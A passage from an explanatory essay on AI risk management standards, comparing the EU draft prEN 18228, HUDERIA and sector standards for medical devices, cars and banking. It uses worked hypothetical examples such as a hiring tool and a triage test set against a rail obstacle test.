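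These frameworks mainly help an organisation pursue its own objectives, which affects what it counts as a risk. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans might treat unfair refusals mostly as a source of lawsuits, and so consider the risk small if rejected applicants seldom sue, however much they lose. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to consider effects on individuals and society. But the European Commission found "foundational differences" between the standard's concept of risk and the AI Act's, and judged the standard unsuitable for meeting the Act's rules on quality management. European standards bodies have considered adopting it anyway, though not as a harmonised standard, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

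### The steps in the European draft

Europe's own general standard for AI risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It comes from a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves. It defines risk as the AI Act does. Its approach comes from product safety, and it borrows some of its vocabulary from the risk management standard for medical devices.

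The process is easiest to follow with an example. A hypothetical company sells a tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs.

The company starts with the tool's intended purpose. The draft uses the AI Act's definition, which includes what the provider writes in its sales materials as well as its instructions. If the company advertises that recruiters need to read only the top ten applications, it has to assess the tool for that use. It also has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which can be deliberate or accidental and can involve other AI systems. For example, a recruiter might use the tool to hire managers, or applicants might have a chatbot fill their letters with words the tool scores highly.

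Next, the company looks for hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. The draft distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm, and one of its annexes gives examples. For the ranking tool, the hazard could be training data from employers who rarely hired people with career gaps. In the risk scenario, the tool learns to rank such people lower, and recruiters stop reading partway down the list. The hazardous situation arises when someone who took parental leave applies to one of these recruiters. The harm is that a qualified person isn't fairly considered.

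The company then estimates the risk. Suppose 10,000 people apply each year, and 800 of them have a gap for parental leave. The tool wrongly pushes 15% of the 800, or 120 people, below the point where many recruiters stop reading. If recruiters never open half of those 120 applications, 60 people miss out on fair consideration, or 75 per 1,000 applicants with such a gap. The company can measure the 15% on test data, but it has to either observe recruiters or guess how many applications they leave unopened.

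The draft has a separate chapter on testing, which covers the test plan, trials in real conditions, monitoring and reporting. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. In a trial in real conditions, recruiters would use the tool for actual vacancies for a limited period, possibly with the applicants' informed consent.

If the risk is too high, the company has to reduce it in the order the AI Act prescribes. Providers first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add safeguards against the remaining risks, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Our company hides employment dates from the model, and the share of wrongly demoted applicants drops from 15% to 5%. That leaves 40 people, and 20 of their applications go unread, or 25 per 1,000. The company compares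 this residual risk with its acceptance threshold.

The draft also requires an evaluation of the overall residual risk, because several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. If five faults each deny a fair hearing to a different 25 people per 1,000, together they deny one to 125 per 1,000. After launch, the provider keeps collecting information about the tool and acts on what it learns.

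### One tool, two limits

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore build the same ranking tool, complete every step, measure the same rate of 25 per 1,000 and still reach opposite conclusions. A company with a limit of 10 would have to improve the tool or keep it off the market, while one with a limit of 50 could release it.

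The draft still restricts which limits a provider can choose. It requires a management policy for setting the criteria, and an annex covers the evidence for them. Providers must also consider the "state of the art", which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice rather than the latest research. If most similar tools on the market achieve 12 per 1,000, company B will find it hard to defend a limit of 50.

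This works only if other providers have measured the same thing and published the results, and for many harms to fundamental rights nobody has. Evidence can show what is achievable and what it would cost, but not how many people it is acceptable to treat unfairly. Choosing that limit is a value judgement, even if the company keeps an objective record of how it chose.

### Why rights resist a single limit

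An annex on fundamental rights covers how their protection varies and how to set criteria for interferences with them. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means it gives guidance without adding requirements.

In EU law, some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. Others, such as privacy, can be limited for another aim if the law provides for it, the core of the right survives, and the interference is necessary and proportionate. Protection can also vary between countries. For example, EU data protection law lets each member state adopt more specific rules for employment, so a hiring tool that is lawful in one country may need changes in another.

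A limit on probability and severity is poorly suited to rights. If a right allows no interference, the acceptable number of violations is zero, and otherwise the acceptable level depends on the purpose of the interference. A camera that records everyone who enters a building interferes with privacy to the same degree at a nuclear plant and a gym, but it is much easier to justify at the plant. Any single limit for privacy would therefore be wrong in one of the two places. The committee had a good legal reason to leave the levels open, and also a practical one, since its members would probably never have agreed on them.

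### What the presumption would rest on

If the Commission cites the finished standard, a provider that carried out the process and met its own criteria would be presumed to conform with the law, so Companies A and B could both receive that presumption.

The presumption has limits, because the AI Act lets national authorities order a provider to act if its system endangers people's health, safety or rights, even if the system complies with the law. But an authority that challenges company B would have to explain why 50 is too many, and the standard contains no figure it could cite.

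The Commission's review could be an obstacle to a standard that leaves limits open. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it checks that a standard's text leaves "no room for arbitrary choices", that the tests are reproducible, and that the requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. Letting each provider choose a limit is hard to reconcile with the first criterion. But the AI Act defines risk management as a continuous process that the provider runs, so a standard for it can hardly avoid regulating what the provider does.

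### The record so far

Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, a briefing for the European Parliament, gives most of the dates in this table.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems, due in April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU published the final AI Act |
| June 2025 | With the first deadline missed, the Commission extended it to August 2025, and the committee missed that too |
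| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agreed on an accelerated procedure |
| January 2026 | The draft standard on quality management failed its enquiry, the stage at which national bodies vote and comment |
| May 2026 | The enquiry on prEN 18228 opened, and the Parliament and Council adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems |
| October 2026 | The Commission cited the quality management standard, EN 18286 |
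| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The accelerated procedure put a small group of experts in charge of finishing six of the most delayed drafts. If national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry, the associations skip the usual formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would then deal with any comments in the next version. Skipping the vote saves months, but a mistake reported during the enquiry could remain in the published standard until the committee revises it.

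EN 18286 didn't benefit from the shortcut. ETUC reported that too few countries were in favour, that they represented too small a share of the population, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and a formal vote closed in June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission announced its citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

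The first harmonised standard under the AI Act applies to every sector and concerns how a provider organises its work, such as its procedures and responsibilities. A company that follows it still needs a way to manage the risks of each system, and there is no cited standard for that yet.

The committee finished its draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026 and ran for 12 weeks. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invited comments in Germany on a bilingual version from 11 September to 11 November. In October the standard was still in development. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

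The Commission cited EN 18286 about eleven weeks after its listed publication date of 4 August. If prEN 18228 is published on schedule and its citation takes as long, the Commission will cite it in mid-June 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have less than six months to apply it before their duties begin. They can start from the draft, but they may have to redo some of the work.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. Marcelin reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points companies to the Code of Practice, which doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

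### A hard subject and a slow procedure

Some of the delay comes from the subject, because harmonised standards had mostly concerned product safety and had never explicitly dealt with fundamental rights, as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory pointed out in questions to the European Commission. The committee could have saved effort by developing the risk management standard jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC, which covers electrical technology. It declined in 2024 because of the European context, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). That was probably wise, given what the Commission later concluded about ISO/IEC 42001.

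In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The main problems they found were with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The right level of detail is hard to settle for any standard that must cover every sector.

Other delays have little to do with AI. The Commission sent its request more than a year before the law was final, so the experts started writing standards while politicians were still changing the text. National bodies from 34 countries take part in the enquiries. In a 2025 presentation to the Council of the EU, the committee asked these bodies to ensure high-quality comments that reflected national consensus, and to support newly appointed experts. After prEN 18228 was completed, about five months passed before its enquiry, while the Commission looked at it and the committee sought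 approval for a revised scope.

The quality management standard failed at the enquiry even though companies have run quality management systems for decades. This suggests that the novelty of AI is not the only obstacle, and that procedure and disagreement between countries also matter a good deal. Some of the 1,288 comments, however, may have reflected real difficulty in adapting a familiar method to the AI Act. Like the US bulletin that the government dropped in 2007, the standard left the acceptable level of risk open but still met disputes about its other contents.

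Who writes the standards is also politically disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee, and wanted the experts' affiliations made public. The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered it, and "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients. In November 2026, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and called the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but still urged more openness.

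Missing standards were one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with final dates as a backstop. That would have given anyone who wanted more time a reason to slow the committee down. The fixed dates in the final law remove this incentive, although lawmakers may now find it harder to convince companies that they won't postpone the duties again.

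A smaller drafting group and fewer votes can fix a slow procedure, but they don't settle how much unfairness is acceptable. A committee under pressure to finish will tend to leave such questions to the provider.

### Too vague to comply with

Critics object that a standard of this kind is longer than the law but just as vague. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) raises this objection about robustness, which the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have at an "appropriate" level. It argues that this requirement means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

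Stroke software might find 95% of bleeds on clean scans, 94% on slightly blurred ones and 80% when the patient has moved. A provider that tests only for blur would report a loss of one percentage point, while one that also tests for movement would report a loss of 15. If the standard requires only tests against "relevant" disturbances, both can say they tested for robustness, and the less careful provider has the better result to show customers. *Lost in Vagueness* found that the planned European standards, which aim to cover every sector, did not yet give providers the range of technical options the Commission had requested.

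The objection is stronger for acceptance thresholds. A company that sets a strict limit may have to delay its product, while a competitor with a lax one can start selling. Both may advertise that they follow the same European standard, and a customer who hasn't seen the limits can't tell which is stricter. Over time, this pressures the careful company to relax its limit.

Vagueness also hurts companies that want to comply. A large company can hire lawyers to decide what is enough and defend the answer in court, but a company with eight employees may spend too much on an assessment nobody required, or decide not to sell the product.

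### Reasons that someone can check

Defenders of process standards reply that a provider has to write down its reasoning, which other people can then check and challenge. The European draft requires a risk management file for this purpose. An auditor can learn from company B's file who chose the limit of 50, what evidence they had, and whether they chose it before or after the test results came in. If company B raised the limit from 20 to 50 in the week the tool scored 25, the auditor can see the problem without a universal threshold.

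The ammonia plant exercise supports this reply. The researchers could explain much of the disagreement only because they could examine each team's assumptions.

However, records help only if someone reads them. For most of the high-risk uses the AI Act lists, including hiring, providers check their own compliance before putting a system on the market, without needing outside approval. Authorities can demand the documents later. If an authority could read 50 files a year and had 2,000 systems on its market, it would get to each file about once in 40 years. In practice, it would mostly read files after a complaint, and job applicants who never learn why they were rejected seldom complain.

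Missing reasons are also easier to challenge than bad ones. A court can readily find that a company gave no evidence for its limit. But if the company gives ten pages of plausible argument for a limit of 50 per 1,000, the court has to decide how much unfairness is too much, the question that the lawmakers and the committee both left open.

Publishing the limits would help with both problems. A provider could keep its test data and design private but disclose the harms it measured, the limit it set for each and the result. Customers and campaigners could then help review these disclosures, and after a few years they could see which limits were normal for hiring tools and that Company B's limit of 50 was unusual. A general standard could require this disclosure without setting any limits, but the figures would be comparable only if companies defined their harms in the same way.

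### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has a general method called HUDERIA for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024. HUDERIA has four parts: an analysis of the risks in an AI system's context, engagement with the people the system could affect, an assessment of the impacts, and a plan for reducing them. Assessors judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

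Focusing on affected people could change what an assessor finds. A company that develops the warehouse hiring tool might never think of parental leave if it works from a list of technical hazards, but recent applicants could well raise it in the first meeting. Considering reversibility separately also helps, because a count of wrongly ranked applications may not distinguish a delayed interview from a lost job.

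HUDERIA doesn't set acceptable levels of risk either, and it has less legal force than a harmonised standard. It is guidance accompanying the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, and governments can adapt the guidance or use another method. Companies that follow it gain no presumption of conformity. Its results also depend on whom the assessor consults. Two teams that both follow the method may list different harms if one meets recent applicants and the other meets a trade union.

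## Sector methods and layered standards

The other main response to the conflict is to write standards that cover fewer systems. A committee that writes only about home blood-glucose meters knows who uses them, what a wrong reading can do to a patient and how accurate existing meters are, so it can agree on a limit that any competent laboratory can check. ISO 15197 requires 95% of a meter's readings to fall within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory's result when blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% at or above that level.

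Few sector standards are that narrow. Those for medical devices, road vehicles and banking each cover many kinds of products, and they differ a lot in how much they specify.

### Bandages, pacemakers and software

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019), which covers every kind of device, including software. ISO confirmed this edition as current in 2025. Makers must follow the usual steps of risk management and set criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels, evidently because even this one sector, which includes both bandages and pacemakers, is too broad for a single limit. The general European draft, prEN 18228, has the same arrangement.

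The performance limits come from standards for particular products, such as glucose meters, and from regulators' decisions. In 2018 the FDA authorised the first AI system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. To meet the targets set before its trial, the system had to find more than 85% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87% and 91%. Those targets suited one disease and one kind of clinic, and would not suit stroke software.

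Guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, came out in June 2026. It helps manufacturers find hazards specific to machine learning. BSI's page for the British edition, *PD CEN ISO/TS 24971-2*, lists bias, problems with training data, and performance that drifts over time. According to ISO (2026), however, the guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. If a tool that uses a large language model to draft discharge letters counts as a medical device, its manufacturer therefore has only the general process in ISO 14971 to follow.

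### Grading hazards in cars

Car makers get more numbers. The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales:

- severity, from light injuries (1) to fatal ones (3)
- exposure, or how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, from very rarely (1) to most of the time (4)
- controllability, or how easily the driver or others can avoid the harm, from easily (1) to hardly at all (3)

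A table converts the ratings into a level from A to D, and adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Brake failure on a motorway would score 3 + 4 + 3 and get a D. If most drivers could still stop safely, controllability would fall to 2 and the level to C.

The level determines how much work the company has to do. At level D, for instance, the standard's target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours. Engineers can work towards such a target because they know how often chips and wires fail.

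A system that detects pedestrians can miss someone even when all its hardware works as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) addresses dangerous behaviour caused by such inadequate outputs. It is a "publicly available specification", a lighter kind of document than a full standard, and is much less concrete than the hardware targets. Its sample text covers the principles of well-understood types of machine learning but does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks. ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, so a company designing a car for 2030 may have to follow a different version.

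### Banks that set their own limits

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is narrower than harm to people. An accurate and profitable loan model that treats some applicants unfairly could therefore have a low model risk, unless it leads to a lawsuit.

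A bank first considers a model's inherent risk, which rises with the model's complexity and number of assumptions. It then considers the model's purpose and how much business depends on it. Independent experts challenge the model, and the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default and 3% did, the bank would check whether the gap exceeded its own performance threshold.

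The guidance contains no threshold of its own. It is also unenforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The 2026 version excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announced a plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. Meanwhile, bankers have to sort out many of the problems themselves, as a commentary in American Banker complained.

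Banking has firm limits for narrower purposes. Since 1996 the international Basel rules have set a test for models that estimate how much a bank could lose on its trades in a day. The bank should lose more than the model's estimate on only 1% of days. Up to four such days in 250 are acceptable, five to nine raise doubts about the model, and ten or more count as failure and require the bank to hold more capital. An accurate model would have five or more such days about 11% of the time by chance, and ten or more almost never. The test works because everyone agrees on what a trading loss is and the bank knows its loss the next day, whereas it may never learn that it refused a loan unfairly.

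The US Treasury took a different approach to the same industry. A partnership it led finished an AI framework for finance in February 2026, according to Braswell's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* presents it as an adaptation of NIST's general framework. KPMG, which contributed to the framework and sells help with using it, explains how it works in *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026).

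The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry coalition, publishes a framework for financial institutions. Each institution fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages of AI adoption. At the first stage 21 control objectives apply, and at the last all 230 do. One objective is to monitor the laws on AI and build them into the institution's policies. A reference guide gives five example controls for each objective and examples of evidence that they work. The coalition told the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that institutions need a way to turn principles into daily control objectives.

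This is much more specific than NIST's framework, but it specifies what the institution should do rather than how much risk it may take. KPMG notes that the framework isn't itself a risk assessment. The stage also describes the whole institution, so a bank with one critical loan model and fifty trivial tools still has to decide how much attention each deserves.

### A medical device under two EU laws

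Makers of medical AI in the EU have to satisfy two laws with different approaches to risk. The Medical Device Regulation requires them to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A device can go on sale if its remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients. The AI Act also requires providers to reduce risks as far as feasible, but its risk management rules don't mention weighing the remaining risk against the system's benefits.

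The difference matters most when a device helps all patients but helps some more than others. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors working alone find 85% of brain bleeds. With new software they find 95% in most patients but only 90% in a minority who had few scans in the training data. Both groups are better off, so the software does well under device law. Under the AI Act, the gap may itself be a risk to equal treatment, which the maker has to reduce if it can. Lowering the detection rate to 90% for everyone would close the gap, but doctors would miss 50 more of every 1,000 bleeds in the larger group, and this approach is unlikely to be favoured under either law. The maker would do better to collect more scans from the minority.

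Medical device makers wanted to follow device law alone. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Its requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. For products in Section B, AI requirements apply through the product law instead. The European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to Section B, but the final compromise on the 2026 amendments did not adopt this, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

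Machinery did move, and DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer at up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE represents the technology industry and the figure is a maximum, but some saving is plausible.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives device makers a weaker remedy. Where a product law already provides equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the matching AI Act requirement through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. The delegated act must name the products, requirements and conditions.

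A maker subject to both laws therefore has several things to do before the high-risk duties begin in August 2028:

- It checks whether its device needs approval from an outside body under device law. If it does, the AI in it is normally high-risk. Some simple devices that makers certify themselves fall outside.
- It extends its existing risk file to cover fundamental rights, and adds what the AI Act requires on data, logging and human oversight. The Act lets companies combine the two risk management processes.
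- It weighs benefits against risks for device law, and also shows that it has reduced the AI Act's risks as far as feasible.
- It gives both sets of evidence to the same outside body, which assesses them in one procedure.
- It watches for a delegated act that removes some of the duplication.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. That criticism seems fair for medical devices until the Commission uses its new power, but too harsh for machinery. The legal position could change again before 2028, because the Commission proposed a reform of device law in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal.

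### How one safety standard became a family

A regulator can combine a general method with sector-specific ones in a layered system. A general standard supplies the vocabulary, the steps and the families of tests, and a profile for each use adds the metrics and limits.

Safety engineers have worked this way for decades. IEC 61508, published from 1998 and revised in 2010, is a general standard for electronic systems that keep people safe, such as one that shuts down an overheating boiler. It defines four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function in continuous use may fail dangerously up to once in 100,000 hours. Each level after that is ten times stricter, so the limit at level 4 is once in 100 million hours.

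A general standard can therefore contain numbers, as long as they form a scale and someone else decides where each function belongs on it. IEC 61511 adapts the approach to chemical and other process plants, IEC 62061 to machinery, and ISO 26262 to cars. Railways and nuclear power have related standards. The adaptations change more than the limits. For example, ISO 26262 takes into account whether the driver can avoid the harm, but a person asleep near a chemical plant can't act to avoid a gas leak.

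Layering standards in this way also has drawbacks. The car standard appeared only in 2011, thirteen years after the first parts of the general one. It replaced the four numbered levels with four lettered ones that don't correspond exactly, so a company that sells the same sensor to car makers and machine builders may have to justify its safety twice.

The precedent supports a layered structure for AI standards more than it supports numerical failure rates. The failure rates work for hardware that breaks at random. Nobody can measure the rate of undiscovered mistakes in software in the same way, so the standard prescribes careful development methods for it. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

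### Profiles for AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes use-case profiles for settings such as hiring or fair housing. Ziosi and colleagues say such profiles could also help in finance and healthcare. NIST also allows profiles that cut across sectors. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists twelve risks and about 200 actions, but generative AI has too many uses for the profile to set a limit for any of them. Adapting a framework to one sector doesn't guarantee limits either, since the Treasury's framework sets none.

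In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Piercosma Bisconti and Marcello Galisai propose that profiles go further. General standards would contain "hooks", places where a profile can insert targets and acceptance criteria. They would also define families of tests, such as how well a system handles unfamiliar data or whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A profile for clinical triage would then set the minimum share of sick patients the system must find and of healthy patients it must clear. It would also specify how common the disease may be in the test population and require the confidence estimates to be accurate in every demographic group.

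The proposal also redefines what it means to reproduce a test, because two runs of the same AI system can give different outputs. A second laboratory must find that the measured properties stay stable, even if the outputs differ. It first repeats the test with the same software versions and random seeds (the numbers that control the system's random choices), then varies the conditions and reports how much the results change. Where nobody knows the right limit yet, the proposal suggests releasing the system to a few users first and watching for trouble before expanding.

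The comparison of twelve assessment frameworks recommends a similar split, based on two stages of harm: a technical failure, such as poor performance on blurred images, and its effect on people. General standards would cover the first stage by listing failures and tests for each type of model or function. For the second, experts in ethics, law and the field concerned would write profiles that rank fairness, reliability and the other dimensions for each use. An assessor could depart from the ranking but would have to justify doing so.

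For example, a hiring profile that fixed the weight given to fairness would stop an employer from quietly choosing a lower weight so that its model passes.

The researchers also want profiles to include a system's benefits, because a medical benefit may justify a trade-off that a commercial one doesn't. For Europe, they recommend putting the rule for combining risks in the standard on conformity assessment and applying it across the other standards. If each committee wrote its own rule, a provider could meet all the standards and still have no consistent overall result.

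### The same test in a clinic and on a train

A made-up example shows how much a shared test can specify. The general standard requires a laboratory to take 1,000 images that contain what the system should find and 1,000 that don't. The laboratory adds blur, noise and partial obstruction at fixed strengths, runs the system, and reports the misses and false alarms with a margin of error.

The laboratory tests two systems. One reads head scans and moves patients with suspected bleeds up the radiologist's queue. The other monitors the track from the front of a train and brakes for obstacles. By coincidence, each finds 930 of its 1,000 targets and raises 120 false alarms.

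| | Clinical triage | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the shared test | 93% found, 12% false alarms | 93% found, 12% false alarms |
| Profile's limit on misses | 10% of bleeds | One in 1,000 approaches to an obstacle |
| Profile's limit on false alarms | 20% of scans without a bleed | One needless braking in 1,000 hours |
| Verdict | Passes | Fails |

The triage system passes even after allowing for a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Its limits can be fairly loose because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, the system moves 93 of them up the queue, along with 108 patients who don't have one. The other seven patients with bleeds wait somewhat longer than they would have without the system. If only 20 patients in 1,000 have a bleed, about six alarms in seven are false, and radiologists may start to ignore them. The profile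 therefore has to specify how common bleeds may be.

The train checks one image a second, so a false alarm rate of 12% means 432 false alarms an hour. The profile allows one in 1,000 hours, or one in 3.6 million images. A perfect score on the laboratory's 1,000 clear images would be far too little evidence that the system meets this limit. If errors are independent, the system would need to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that it does.

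Misses are harder to judge. If the train gets five images of an obstacle while it can still stop, and the errors are independent, it misses the obstacle in all five about once in 600,000 approaches. But fog that hides a fallen tree in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the true figure could be closer to 7%, the miss rate for a single image. A train at 160 km/h also needs roughly a kilometre to stop, so detecting the tree at 200 metres is too late.

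The two profiles can share the disturbances, the software and the laboratory's expertise, which would save a good deal of work. They need different limits, and also different units, because the clinic counts scans while the railway counts hours and approaches. A general standard that allowed only "share of images" would give the railway a measure it couldn't use.

### Systems that fit no sector

Sector methods don't cover every AI system. A tool that schedules nurses' shifts is used in a hospital but isn't a medical device. A chatbot that answers questions about health insurance could fall under rules for finance, health or consumer protection, or be mostly outside all three.

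General-purpose AI widens this gap. The 2026 guidance for medical devices excludes large language models, and the 2026 US banking guidance excludes generative AI and agents, although such systems were already in wide use. Neither group had established methods to recommend, so it was honest to exclude these systems. But two of the most experienced sectors have therefore left out the AI systems whose risks are hardest to assess. The general layer, such as ISO 14971 or a bank's ordinary controls, still applies, but it does not set the limits.

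Some companies can also influence which rules apply to them. After the 2026 amendments, an AI component has a "safety function" under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or better performance don't count. This spares makers of harmless features, but it gives a company a reason to describe a borderline feature as a performance aid.

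### When the layers disagree

Layers can also overlap or contradict each other. If two of them set limits on the same measure, the company can follow the stricter one, unless meeting one limit means breaking the other. For example, a safety profile might require a hospital to keep records of an AI system's outputs for five years so that investigators can trace an accident, while a privacy profile requires it to delete them after one. Someone with authority over both profiles then has to decide how long the hospital keeps the records.

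Bisconti and Galisai warn that a control may also go unchecked because the authority for a sector and the authority for digital technology each assume that the other is checking it. They recommend cooperation and training across the two fields. A simpler precaution would be for every profile to name the authority responsible for each of its limits.

### The cost of narrow profiles

Layering saves the most work for companies that sell to several sectors. If the general evidence for a product takes 300 hours and each sector profile adds 100, a company selling to four sectors spends 700 hours, compared with 1,600 for four separate assessments. A small company with one product for one sector spends 400 hours either way, and has fewer staff to share the work. It gains only if the shared layer makes tools and advice cheaper.

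Somebody also has to decide how narrow each profile should be. "Healthcare" is too broad for a useful limit, "clinical decision support" is better, and "software that looks for bleeds on emergency CT scans" is narrow enough to set numerical limits. But each narrower profile is another document to write and keep current. If a profile takes 2,000 hours of expert time and saves 40 hours per assessment, it takes 50 assessments to save as much time as it took. Assessing each of NICE's thirteen stroke products once wouldn't reach that number, but having each of England's 107 stroke units assess its own use of the software would.

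A committee could start with a broad profile and split it when one limit is clearly too strict or too lenient for some of the systems the profile covers. Requests for a split will often come from companies that fail the limit, so the committee should ask for evidence that their systems pose a different risk. Very narrow profiles are also hard to staff, because few experts can write them and many of those experts work for the companies concerned.

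### Britain's regulators and the EU's general law

In a 2023 white paper, the British government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and ways to challenge a decision. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields, without a new general law. The EU instead passed a general law and designed it to work alongside its product laws.

| | Britain | EU |
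|---|---|---|
| Systems that fit no sector | General laws on data protection, equality and consumers apply | The AI Act covers the high-risk uses it lists, whatever the sector |
| Overlaps | Regulators coordinate among themselves | The law says how it combines with product laws, and the Commission can limit duplicates |
| Small companies | Few duties specific to AI, but sometimes several regulators to consult | More duties, with some relief for smaller firms |
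| Who decides how narrow the rules are | Each regulator | Lawmakers for the categories, standards committees for much of the detail |
| Position in 2026 | No general AI law | Some duties apply, but lawmakers have postponed those for high-risk systems |

Britain's approach makes it easier to write narrow rules. A rail or medicines regulator can set a limit for its own field without the agreement of 34 national standards bodies. But it will do so only if it has the powers, staff and interest. Recruitment has no regulator of its own in Britain, so a company selling a hiring tool has to work out its duties from data protection and equality law. Under the AI Act, the same tool is listed as high-risk, and its provider will have to assess the risks before selling it.

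The EU and British systems have moved a little closer together. The EU moved machinery to Section B, which makes it rely more on a sector law. Britain's government has published general guidance, such as its September toolkit for public bodies, and in 2024 it promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models.

British companies that sell in the EU have to meet the AI Act anyway. But British regulators have not yet set a limit on how many applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject, and the European draft standard leaves that limit to the provider.
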